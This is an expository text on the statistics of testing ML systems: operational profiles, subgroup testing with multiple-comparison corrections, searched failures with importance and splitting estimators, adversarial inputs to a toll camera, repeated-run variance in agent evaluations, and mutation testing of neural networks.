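A profile with two classes is easy to write down, but the number of classes grows quickly once the profile also covers weather, vehicle type, speed and dirt on the lens. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), who had both worked on the KI-LOK draft, propose a method for such cases in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. Their method supplies the population that the draft's significance check needs, and testers can apply it without access to the model's internals or its training.

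One approach starts with an *ontology*, a structured description of the things that can occur in the system's surroundings, with their properties and relations. For example, a person has a sex, an age and a height, with height divided into four ranges. Each combination of properties, such as being a teenager between 0.8 and 1.65 metres tall, forms a cell, and every possible input belongs to exactly one cell.

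Engineers already divide the inputs of ordinary software in this way. To keep the number of tests small, they often use *n-wise testing*, which covers every combination of any *n* properties at least once. The tests are spread fairly evenly over the cells, regardless of how common each cell is in use. Wiesbrock and Großmann tried this on a program that detects objects in everyday photographs. As they raised *n* from two to four, the selected images resembled the training data less and less. They conclude that *n*-wise testing cannot reproduce the accuracy that a developer reports.

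They therefore attach a probability to every cell and call the result a *probabilistically extended ontology*. Testers write down a distribution for each property, taken from published statistics or from a standard curve such as the normal distribution for height. They then add dependencies, such as how height depends on age. The finished model is an operational profile that the customer and developer can read and dispute. Testers draw cells at random according to their probabilities and turn each one into a concrete test case.

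Wiesbrock and Großmann adapt a rule from conventional testing, the *uniformity hypothesis*, to decide how finely to divide the inputs. If a tester of car brakes treats 30 to 80 km/h as one range, she assumes that a test at 35 km/h has the same result as one at 72 km/h. This assumption is too strong for a trained model, which may classify one lorry correctly and misclassify a similar one. Their version requires only that all tests from one cell have the same *probability* of failing, and testers keep splitting cells until they expect this to be true. If the camera system misclassifies lorries at night more often in rain, the cell "lorry at night" is too coarse.

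The hypothesis is hard to apply, because testers would need many results from a cell to notice that its failure probability varies. Wiesbrock admits in his 2026 report that systematic refinement is "hardly possible" with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as practicable. A cell that contains a single photograph also satisfies the hypothesis trivially, because a model that gives the same answer every time fails on that photograph either always or never.

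### When to stop testing

Testers can also use the model to calculate how many tests they need. For a single cell, Wiesbrock and Großmann consider a developer who claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. If the testers accept a 20% risk of confirming a false claim and a 20% risk of rejecting a true one, they must run at least 9,326 tests and allow at most 513 failures.

By the binomial formula, a system with a true failure rate of 5% passes this test about 99% of the time. With a rate of 5.5%, at the edge of the claimed range, it passes about half the time, and with 6% only about 2% of the time. The risk of confirming a false claim drops to 20% only when the true rate reaches about 5.7%. Testers who use this criterion therefore still have to specify how large an excess over 5.5% they want to detect. A 20% risk is high for a safety-critical product.

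Running 9,326 tests in every cell would be far too expensive. Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest generating test cases by computer and using *stratified sampling*, in which testers run a few tests in each cell and then concentrate on the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty. If a cell has produced no failures in *n* tests, they cautiously use a failure rate of 1/(*n* + 1) instead of zero. The standard rule for dividing up the tests, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is:

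*nᵢ* proportional to *φᵢ* · √(*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*))

The paper omits the square root from this rule, and the error removes the rule's benefit, because the resulting average is exactly as precise as one from sampling each cell in proportion to its share. In the lane with 30% night traffic, the correct rule assigns 56% of the photographs to the night and reaches the same precision with about a quarter fewer photographs.

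### How far the method has been tried

Wiesbrock and Großmann trained a classifier on PETA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and chose test images in five ways. The developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5%. Selecting images evenly over the cells gave a markedly different result. Matching the distribution of each property brought the result closer to the developer's figure, and it hardly mattered whether the distributions came from PETA or from web statistics and the researchers' own experience. Including dependencies between properties brought it closer still. In *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) conclude from such experiments that the statistics of the test data strongly influence the measured accuracy.

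This is good evidence that the mix of test images matters, but weak evidence that the method gives the right error rate in use, because the test images came from the training data and the researchers measured success by agreement with the developer's own figure.

The wider trials are at an early stage. *Probabilistically Extended Ontologies a basis for systematic testing of ML-based systems* (Wiesbrock and Grossmann, 2024) adds probabilities to published ontologies of driving scenes. The KI-LOK project built software that samples railway scenes from such an ontology, renders them in a three-dimensional simulation and shows them to an object detector. Because the software constructs each scene, testers know the right answer without having to label it.

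In 2026, Wiesbrock still described the project's railway model as rudimentary and the trial as exploratory. In his worked example, car speeds follow a uniform distribution and cars do not slow down before a level crossing, although he notes that real drivers do. He says the next step is a thorough trial on a concrete AI system, followed by a comparison with conventional methods. Comparing a failure rate predicted this way with one counted in service would be even more convincing.

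### Groups that an average hides

Even with a correct profile, a system can meet its overall error limit while failing one group too often. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that may miss at most one in 10⁸ people on a railway track. It misses one in 10¹⁰ people with light skin and two in 10⁸ people with dark skin. If both groups are equally large, the average is about one in 10⁸, and the detector meets its requirement. Wiesbrock argues that the limit has to hold for each group separately. The 2024 paper had proposed a weaker remedy, giving all skin colours equal probability in the test. In this example they already have equal probability, and the average still hides the difference.

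Setting a separate limit on the error rate for each subgroup requires a separate sample from each. The zero-failure formula requires 149 photographs without an error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 2%. An operator who wants to show this for ten subgroups needs 1,490 photographs, and those from rare subgroups may take months to collect.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. Suppose the inspector tests 100 subgroups at the 5% level, and the camera is exactly at the limit in all of them. She should expect about five alarms, all of them false, and the chance of at least one is 99.4% if the tests are independent. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that even eight independent tests give a 34% chance of a false alarm.

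The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm across the subgroups at or below 5%. For 100 subgroups, it lowers the significance level of each test to 0.05%. If each subgroup has 200 vehicles and the error rate limit is 5%, the inspector needs 22 errors to raise an alarm instead of 16. Her chance of catching a subgroup with a 10% error rate falls from 86% to 35%.

A milder approach is to limit the *false-discovery rate*, which is the average share of false alarms among all alarms. The usual method comes from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg. The inspector sorts her *m* p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest *k* that satisfies:

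*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ (*k* / *m*) · 0.05

She then flags the *k* subgroups with the smallest p-values. Suppose the four smallest of her 100 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0014 and 0.0019, and all the others are above 0.1. Their thresholds are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0020, so she flags all four subgroups, while Bonferroni would flag only one.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, but subgroups such as "night", "rain" and "lorries in rain" overlap in complicated ways. A variant by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli is valid under any dependence, but it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 5.19 for 100 tests. With these p-values, it would flag no subgroup.

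Newer proofs also depend on conditions. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits false flags if no group is vanishingly small and the tester knows the reference value beforehand. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compares several tests in simulations that also assume a known reference value and use groups that do not overlap. The toll operator's contract supplies the reference value, but the operator's subgroups overlap.

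Small subgroups are hard to assess under any correction. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for groups of patients on whom clinical prediction models disagree. The broad group with cardiac diagnoses gave the strongest signal with adequate power, while smaller combinations within it gave less certain estimates. The paper recommends that auditors report the power and the correction they used along with the estimated differences.

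### Searching for subgroups automatically

Testers often do not know which subgroups to examine. Chung and colleagues built a program, Slice Finder, that searches for them. A *slice* is a set of examples that share certain properties, such as "night" or "night and lorry". The program compares the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are, inside and outside the slice. It requires the difference to be statistically significant and also large, as measured by the *effect size*:

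effect size = √2 · (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

An effect size of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If each wrong output has a loss of one and each correct output a loss of zero, the night photographs have an effect size of 0.61. The second condition removes differences that are significant only because the slices are very large. On census data, a model that predicted incomes had a higher loss for people in professional occupations than for men (0.45 against 0.41) but a smaller effect size (0.18 against 0.28).

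Slice Finder first checks slices defined by one property, then adds properties only to slices it has not yet flagged. It gives priority to simple descriptions and large slices. Because the number of tests isn't known in advance, it uses *α-investing*, in which each test reduces an error allowance and each discovery increases it.

Slice Finder's null hypothesis is that the model does no worse inside the slice than outside it. This differs from the operator's requirement that the error rate stay within a limit. A camera that misreads 1% of vehicles by day and 4% at night may show a significant difference and still meet a 5% limit in both.

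In *Context-Aware Testing*, Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) argue that programs like this test too many meaningless hypotheses. When they added artificial, irrelevant columns to five data sets, such programs increasingly used those columns to describe failing subgroups. Their own program, SMART, uses a large language model to suggest where the tested model is likely to fail, then checks the suggestions against data. For a medical data set, it suggested that predictions would be worse for elderly patients and for patients with several illnesses. The data supported the first suggestion, with a difference in accuracy of 19 percentage points, but not the second.

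On unseen data about prostate cancer, the worst subgroup that SMART found differed from the other patients by 37 percentage points in accuracy. The best competing program reached 26 points and Slice Finder only one, although a comparison by size of gap is hard on a program that looks for large, simple slices first. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues made a model unreliable on one, two or three of five simulated subgroups and recorded the share that each program missed:

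| Program | One failing subgroup | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| Divexplorer | 5% | 40% | 72% |
| Sliceline | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Autostrat | 75% | 88% | 92% |

The simulated data described people by gender, race, age, income and education, which are probably among the first properties a language model would suggest. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about failures that nobody would guess, such as a camera that misreads lorries with one brand of mudguard. SMART works only on tables and needs meaningful column names. It also receives information about the model's failures on the training data, so testers have to check its suggestions on other data.

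### Drawing the group around the error

Any wrong output gives a 100% failure rate if its subgroup is defined narrowly enough. Suppose the camera misread a lorry with a dented bumper at 18:42 on 3 November, and no other such lorry passed in that minute. The camera then failed on every vehicle in that subgroup. This would even count as significant in a careless test at the 5% level, because a camera at the 2% limit has only a 2% chance of misreading a single vehicle. An inspector who did this for each of the 200 errors would wrongly conclude that the camera had failed 200 times over, although its error rate is exactly at the limit.

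The effect size makes the problem worse, because a slice containing only one misread photograph has zero variance and an effect size of about 10, far above the 1.3 that counts as very large.

One defence is to correct for every subgroup that the inspector could have described. If each photograph has 20 yes-or-no properties, and a description may require, exclude or ignore each one, there are 3²⁰ or about 3.5 billion descriptions. The Bonferroni correction then requires a p-value below 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The p-value for the dented lorry is far above this threshold, but the one for the night photographs is below it. If the error rate were at the 2% limit, the probability of at least 20 errors in 100 would be about 10⁻¹⁴. So even an inspector who noticed the night errors only afterwards has shown a failure at night, provided the photographs are a fair sample of night traffic. However, the correction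 would miss most smaller breaches. It also requires a fixed list of properties, because if the inspector can invent new properties, there is no fixed number of descriptions to correct for.

A simpler rule is to name the subgroups before the test. The inspector then has few tests to correct for and cannot choose groups to fit the errors. But she misses failures she did not anticipate, including some that occur where named groups overlap. Suppose cars by day, cars at night, lorries by day and lorries at night each make up a quarter of the traffic, and the camera misreads 8% of cars by day, 8% of lorries at night and nothing else. If the named groups are cars, lorries, day and night, each has an error rate of 4%, so the camera meets a 5% limit in every group even though it misreads 8% of the vehicles in two of the four combinations.

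Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms call this problem *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments in which common methods for making models fair often met their targets for each named group but missed them substantially for combinations of groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that finding a badly treated group among these combinations is computationally as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, roughly the task of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than guessing. That task is intractable in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often manage it in practice.

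Testers can also set a minimum subgroup size. *AutoSlicer* (2022), another program for finding slices, ignores those below a chosen number of examples, which also shortens the search. With a minimum of 100 photographs and a 2% limit, the inspector needs six errors to reject a subgroup at the 5% level, so one misread lorry is no longer enough. She can still pick the worst of many large groups, so she must also correct for the search. The rule also leaves small groups unprotected. If only 40 vehicles in the test set carry wheelchair ramps, the camera could misread them all without exceeding any subgroup limit.

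The third rule is to test a suspicious subgroup again on fresh data. *SubROC* (2025) divides a data set in two, searches for exceptional subgroups in one part and tests them in the other. It compares each subgroup with 1,000 random sets of the same size and class balance, then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. The inspector can search the first part freely, because the errors that suggest a subgroup there don't count as evidence against the camera. Requiring fresh data also excludes the dented lorry, because no later vehicle can pass at 18:42 on that 3 November, and showing the camera the old photograph again adds no new vehicle to the count.

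Splitting the data reduces statistical power, though. With 100 night photographs and a 2% limit, the inspector has a 94% chance of detecting a true error rate of 10%. If she uses half of them for the search, her chance falls to 75%. Collecting new photographs avoids this loss but takes time. If a subgroup makes up one vehicle in 10,000, about a million vehicles must pass to yield 100 new examples, and until then the camera may keep charging those drivers the wrong rate.

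## What does a counterexample found by deliberate search show?

If a weakness affects one vehicle in 10,000, an inspector who samples ordinary traffic may never see it. Many testers therefore search for wrong outputs deliberately. A *test input generator* alters existing inputs or creates new ones until the model's answer changes. An *adversarial attack* searches for alterations that change the answer but are too small for people to notice. In a simulator, a search program can adjust the traffic or the sensor errors to try to cause a crash.

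Deliberate search can find failures in far fewer runs than random sampling. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a simulated car to brake for an obstacle in 15,000 practice runs. To find ten failures, random sampling then took an average of 30,298 runs per failure, while two search methods that had learned from failures during training took 24 and six. At the failure rate found by random sampling, 15,000 random runs would have about a 61% chance of producing no failures.

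### The yield of a search is not a failure rate

A deliberate search favours inputs that the system is likely to get wrong, so the share it gets wrong does not estimate the failure rate in use. Suppose a search program generates 1,000 toll photographs and the camera misreads 50 of them. The camera may still misread only one vehicle in a million on the road if photographs like these hardly ever occur there.

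Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured both quantities. They simulated a self-driving car with noisy sensors at a crossroads, where a second vehicle arrived from one of four directions. Three weeks of random runs on a computer cluster gave the collision rate for each direction. They also trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into samples step by step, to generate sensor errors that cause collisions.

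| Second vehicle comes from | Collisions per million random runs | Collisions in searched runs |
|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.34% |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60% |
| North | 757 | 0.48% |

For the south, the yield is almost 150,000 times the collision rate. The yields also rank the directions incorrectly, because the direction with the fewest collisions in random runs has the highest yield and the one with the most has the lowest.

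How often a search finds failures also depends on the search method. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested commercial software for self-driving trucks in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in ahead. The truck never collided in 2,000 random runs. With the same software, it collided in 94.6% of 300 runs under a search method that rewards a learning program for causing collisions with sensor errors that are as probable as possible. It collided in about 3% of runs under a method based on a diffusion model. The first method tended to repeat a single pattern of sensor errors, while the second found more varied and more probable failures.

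The random runs show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 0.15% for this manoeuvre and this model of sensor errors. The collisions found by search add only that the rate is not zero.

The number of counterexamples a search finds is also unreliable evidence, because many may be near-duplicates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 test scenarios, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect the car's decisions.

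A collision found by deliberate search still refutes an absolute requirement, such as that the truck never hits a vehicle that cuts in, however improbable the collision is. But *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) argues that one learns little about a car in city traffic from finding a failure, because it is trivial to show that some failure exists there. The paper therefore estimates how often failures occur.

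### Turning searched failures into a rate

Testers can estimate a rate from searched cases if they know how the search chose them. The method, *importance sampling*, gives each failure a weight:

estimated rate = (1/*n*) · Σ *fᵢ* · *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *fᵢ* is 1 if the output for input *xᵢ* is wrong and 0 if right, *p* is the input's probability in use, and *q* is its probability under the search. If the search picks an input 1,000 times as often as it occurs on the road, a failure on that input has a weight of 1/1,000.

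Suppose lorries with polished tanks in low sun make up one vehicle in 100,000. The inspector takes 500 of her 1,000 photographs from this group and 500 from all other traffic. The camera misreads 50 of the polished lorries and nothing else. Each of these errors has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is:

50 · 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.000001

The 5% yield has become an estimated error rate of one in a million. However, each photograph of the other traffic has a weight of almost 2, so a single error among those would have raised the estimate to 0.2%, which is 2,000 times as high. After 500 such photographs without an error, the inspector can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate in ordinary traffic is below about 0.6%. She should therefore believe the one-in-a-million figure only if she has other evidence that the camera almost never misreads ordinary vehicles.

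The estimate becomes unreliable whenever the search rarely picks inputs that are common in use and sometimes fail. If the search never picks them, the estimate leaves out their failures, and the results don't show that anything is missing. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), the estimates are right on average, but with few simulations it is hard to say how far off a single estimate may be. The paper proposes an estimator with guarantees for limited numbers of runs.

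The weights vary widely when inputs have many components. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the sensor errors in one run are 92 numbers, four for each of 23 observations. If the ratio *p*/*q* is 10% higher in one run than in another for each of these numbers, the two runs' weights differ by a factor of 1.1⁹², or about 6,400. A few runs can then dominate the estimate.

Many attack programs repeatedly change an input in whatever direction makes an error more likely, rather than sampling from a known distribution. Nobody can state *q* for the errors they find, so testers can't weight those errors.

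### Approaching rare failures in steps

*Multilevel splitting* avoids the erratic weights by breaking one small probability into several larger ones. The tester draws 10,000 inputs from the operational profile and scores how close each comes to failing. She keeps the closest tenth and creates variants of them until she has 10,000 again. She accepts variants by a rule that preserves their relative frequencies in the profile, and discards any that score below the lowest-scoring input she kept. Then she repeats the selection and variation on the new set. If she keeps a tenth five times and 30% of the last set fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵ · 0.3, or three in a million.

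Sinha and colleagues' method, *neural bridge sampling*, replaces the hard cut-offs with gradual ones and uses a neural network to make successive sets of inputs overlap better. They compared it with random sampling and splitting at equal cost, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator queries per estimate. The errors below are the square roots of the mean-square errors they report over ten trials:

| Simulated system | Failures per million runs | Typical error, random sampling | Typical error, splitting | Typical error, neural bridge sampling |
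|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing program A | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program B | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

At 23 failures per million, 100,000 random rocket landings produce only two or three failures, so an estimate from random sampling is typically off by about as much as the estimate itself. For the hill-climbing car, splitting did worse than random sampling because the failing inputs formed a very irregular region. The two racing programs had nearly the same average score, 903 and 899 points, but program A failed badly more than twice as often as the other. The reference failure rates for both programs are uncertain because they come from only two million random runs.

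A newer method, described in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), adapts a mixture of search distributions in a few rounds. The paper reports accurate estimates for probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000, though on numerical examples. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for self-driving cars, already use a form of splitting but have trouble with scenarios with many variables.

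All these estimates depend on the assumed distribution of inputs. Sinha and colleagues take that distribution as known, and warn that a gap between simulation and reality could cause overconfidence. Warner and colleagues assumed the largest sensor errors that a specification would permit instead of measuring the truck's real ones, and they did not estimate a collision rate. Wang and colleagues chose a noise level that would produce enough collisions to count, so their rate of 1.45 collisions per million applies to the simulation and not to any real crossroads.

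### How much of a neighbourhood fails

Probabilities can also refine the test for adversarial examples. Under the definition of local robustness given earlier, a model violates robustness if even one small alteration to a photograph changes its answer. Suppose a model mislabels one lorry photograph as "car" after one in ten small alterations, and another after one in a trillion. Both cases violate the definition, but a random small alteration is far less likely to cause an error in the second.

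Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, therefore estimate the probability of a violation:

*I* = Pr[*s*(*X*) ≥ 0], with *X* drawn from the neighbourhood of *x*

For a classifier, *s* is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class, so it reaches zero when another class ties with the original. *I* measures how common violations are, and it is zero if no alteration changes the answer.

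Webb and colleagues estimated *I* by splitting. They tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that other researchers had specified. Formal verification could settle all 500, and 172 of them could be violated. Splitting classified every property correctly, typically in about three seconds. Random sampling, with ten billion samples, took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest violations. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million adjustable numbers, far too large for the verification methods of the time. But when splitting finds no violation, this shows only that violations are probably very rare.

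Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn the same idea into a requirement. They call a network *probabilistically robust* if it meets the robustness condition with probability at least 1 − *ε* over the inputs it receives. They argue that the worst-case definition is too strong for practical networks, and that real inputs usually come from non-hostile sources. Their definition limits the rate of failures instead of forbidding them all, so someone again has to choose the input distribution. Webb and colleagues altered all pixels uniformly at random, but spray or a dirty lens alters a photograph differently, so a tiny *I* under uniform noise is weak evidence of how a network will handle images from a camera in the rain.

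### Whether the input should count

A counterexample refutes only claims that cover its input. Other researchers had proved that the hill-climbing car's controller succeeds from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed and found the 16 failures per million. The proof is still correct, but anyone who needs the car to start while rolling can't rely on it.

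With generated images, it may even be unclear whether the model made a mistake. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input *valid* if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. They ran five generators on models that classify handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and everyday objects. The generators started from images of a known class, such as the digit 5, and altered them until the model gave another answer. Each generator produced 100 images for each of the two digit tasks and 20 for the object task, which one generator could not handle. Two of 220 online workers judged each image, and the researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity.

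Automatic checks, which flag images unlike the training data, rated 84% of the images as valid and agreed with people 78% of the time. But a valid image may no longer show the original class. For house numbers, people still saw the original digit in only 38% of the valid images on average. People judged 90% of the house numbers from one generator, Sinvad, to be valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original 5. If a generator turns a 5 into a 1 and the model answers "1", the tool reports an error even though the model is right. Based on the published percentages, only about 115 of the 500 generated house numbers were confirmed mistakes.

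An input can also be readable but require something impossible. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) describe an autopilot that must climb to a set altitude while the test holds the aircraft's nose down. They call a failure *spurious* if the test breaks an assumption about the system's surroundings. To find such cases, they build a *failure model*, a set of rules that people can read and that predict which inputs fail. A program runs some tests, trains fast approximations of the system to predict the results of many more, and derives the rules from both the actual and the predicted results.

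Jodat and colleagues tried this on 16 requirements for control systems and a network router, none of them deep-learning models. The failure models predicted the results of new random tests with 83% accuracy on average. The researchers examined the rules whose failure predictions were always correct. Using the aircraft's handbook, they confirmed that 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described spurious failures, and an expert confirmed the same for all seven router rules. The other nine autopilot rules may describe real faults or may need further expertise to explain.

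A rule that predicts failure for every input in a region isn't enough by itself to tell an impossible demand from a serious fault, because either can make every input there fail. The handbook was useful evidence because its instructions to pilots did not depend on the test results. As with subgroups and discarded photographs, the contract has to list the excluded conditions before the search begins. Jodat and colleagues add that a system still needs safeguards against invalid inputs, since people make mistakes and sensors break. A blank photograph has no correct class, but the operator can require the camera to report that the photograph is unreadable.

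In the truck simulation, Warner and colleagues classed four of nine collisions from the diffusion-based search as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can. Whether these should count as failures is debatable, because the required braking did not exceed the truck's ability until 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so an earlier decision might have prevented some of the collisions.

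### When somebody chooses the input

Reliability engineers justify ignoring inputs that never occur by pointing out that importance sampling gives inputs with *p*(*x*) = 0 a weight of zero, however many failures a search finds among them. Vardhan and Sztipanovits go further and consider it unjustified to demand that a model work on inputs outside its training distribution. Under that standard, a supplier could decide what its camera must handle by choosing the training data, and one that left out night photographs could disclaim every error after dark.

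Security researchers object that *p* is not fixed if an opponent chooses the input. Suppose a search finds a sticker that makes the camera read a lorry as a car. No vehicle carried this sticker last year, so its estimated frequency is zero. Once hauliers learn that it halves their toll, many lorries may carry it. If lorries make up 20% of the traffic and one in 20 of them fools the camera with the sticker, the camera's error rate rises by about one percentage point. That would take a camera with a 1.5% error rate over the 2% limit, and the operator could not have predicted the rise from any sample of past traffic.

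Webb and colleagues concede that their measure of how common counterexamples are may not suit cases with an effective adversary, where the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more. Their method can also miss extremely rare counterexamples.

Which side is right about an input depends on whether someone would gain from the error and could produce the input. A lorry driver gains if the camera outputs "car", but no car driver wants to pay the lorry rate, so the operator can judge cars misclassified as lorries by how often they ordinarily occur. A lorry driver can put a sticker on the lorry but can't alter individual pixels after the camera has taken the photograph. Somebody who has broken into the operator's network could alter them, but could probably also change the bill directly. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-altering generators more relevant to security testing than to functional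 testing, because such alterations rarely occur naturally unless the camera malfunctions.

The opponent also has to find an input that works more than once. A sticker that fools the camera in one digital photograph may fail when the lorry is dirty or the sun is low. The inspector can print the sticker, put it on a test lorry and send the lorry through the lane many times in different weather. The success rate is a fair estimate of how often this sticker would work for a cheating driver, though another search may find a better one. It doesn't show how often the driver would get past the whole toll plaza, because the axle sensor might still catch the lorry.

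## How is a failure established when repeated runs disagree?

The toll camera gives the same answer whenever it receives the same photograph, so an inspector learns nothing by retesting it on a photograph it has misread. Other ML systems give different results when a tester repeats exactly the same test.

Retraining a model can change its outputs. Training usually starts from random numbers, so a supplier who trains a model twice on the same photographs gets two models that disagree about some vehicles. To test a claim about the training method, the supplier has to count *training runs*. Outputs can also vary without retraining. A *generative model*, such as a large language model, typically draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so it may answer the same question correctly on one *call* and incorrectly on the next. The test environment can vary too. In an unstable driving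 simulator, a car may stop in time in one *simulation* and hit the obstacle in the next, even though the tester changed nothing.

Treating every result as a separate observation makes a failure rate look more certain than it is. Suppose a supplier trains five versions of a toll model and tests each on the same 2,000 photographs. The 10,000 results come from only five training runs and 2,000 vehicles. If the versions misread 3.9%, 4.4%, 4.6%, 5.1% and 5.5% of the photographs, the average is below the 5% limit, but two of the five versions are above it. An operator who buys one finished model needs to test only that model. If the supplier retrains the model every month, the operator should test each new version.

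### Repeated calls

Suppose the operator uses a language model to answer drivers who dispute a charge. For one letter, about a lorry towing a broken-down car, the model gives the wrong refund in 10% of calls. A tester who tries the letter once has a 90% chance of getting a correct answer, and may conclude that the model handles the letter correctly. By the zero-failure formula, with 0.9 in place of 0.99, she needs 29 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

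A developer who can't reproduce an intermittent failure has not refuted it. A model that gets the same input wrong in 10% of calls will still answer correctly 20 times in a row 12% of the time. The tester should therefore save the failing answer and the settings that produced it.

A hundred calls with this letter would give a fair estimate of its error rate, but would reveal almost nothing about other letters. If a tester runs *t* tasks *m* times each, the variance of the average score is:

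variance = *B*/*t* + *W*/(*t* · *m*)

Here *B* is the variance between tasks and *W* is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the part that depends on *W*. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports both for an *agent*, a program in which a language model chooses actions and uses tools to complete a task. With Anthropic's model Sonnet on 87 tasks, *B* was 0.143 and *W* was 0.040. At those values, the standard error is 0.043 for 100 tasks run once each, 0.087 for 20 tasks run five times each, and 0.38 for one task run 100 times.

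Tasks can also resemble each other. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates scenarios, task instances and repeated samples. For the toll operator, a scenario could be disputes about trailers, a task instance could be one driver's letter, and a sample could be one answer to that letter. A test with 100 letters about trailers would then cover only one scenario.

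The correction for grouped benchmark questions described earlier also works for repeated runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. It computed confidence intervals by drawing tasks at random and keeping all 20 results for each task together. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of runs, with a 95% interval from 43.1% to 49.4%. Treating the 10,140 runs as independent would have given an interval from 45.3% to 47.3%, less than a third as wide.

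### Retraining and artificial faults

Developers of ordinary software can check their tests by *mutation testing*. A tool adds a small fault to the program, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and reruns the tests on this *mutant*. A test that passed before and now fails has *killed* the mutant. If every test still passes, the tests would probably miss similar real faults.

With neural networks, a changed output does not show that a test has detected the planted fault, because retraining alone changes some outputs. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, therefore use a statistical definition. They train the original network 20 times and the mutated one 20 times, then measure the accuracy of all 40 networks on the test set. The mutant counts as killed if the difference is significant and large enough:

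*p* < 0.05 and *d* ≥ 0.5

The effect size *d* works as in Slice Finder, except that it compares the gap between the two average accuracies with the standard deviation between training runs. Humbatova and colleagues based their artificial faults on studies of real ones. Their tool can, for example, delete part of the training data or change some of its labels.

An effect of *d* = 0.5 can be tiny in practice. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) trained 200 unmutated networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy averaged 99.15%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, so half a standard deviation is three images in a test set of 10,000. The condition on *d* also has little influence with 20 runs on each side, because a standard comparison of two averages is significant only if *d* is at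 least about 0.64. The condition starts to matter at slightly more than 30 runs on each side.

Tambon and colleagues then asked whether the verdict depends on which 20 networks a tester trains. They deleted different shares of the training data and trained 200 networks for each share. They repeatedly drew 20 original and 20 mutated networks from these and applied DeepCrime's rule. The last column of the table below gives the verdict they obtained from the networks DeepCrime's developers published.

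| Training data deleted | Draws in which the mutant was killed | Verdict with DeepCrime's networks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6% | – |
| 3% | 13% | not killed |
| 9% | 45% | killed |
| 12% | 47% | not killed |
| 19% | 85% | killed |
| 31% | 100% | killed |

With 9% of the data deleted, two testers who each trained their own networks would disagree about half the time. Results from DeepCrime's networks suggest that the test set detects the deletion of 9% of the data but not of 12%.

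Much of this variation is normal for a significance test, although Tambon and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable. The 6% for unmutated networks is close to the 5% false-alarm rate set by the significance level, and the percentages for the mutants are the test's power. "Not killed" is best read as "no verdict", like the inspector's 12 errors in 200. More training runs would increase the power, but verdicts would remain unstable for mutants whose true effect is close to 0.5.

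The remedy that Tambon and colleagues propose is to report how likely a mutant is to be killed. They draw 100 pairs of samples from the 200 original and 200 mutated networks and count the number *k* of draws in which the rule kills the mutant. Starting from a prior that treats all kill probabilities as equally likely, they obtain this posterior:

kill probability ~ Beta(1 + *k*, 101 − *k*)

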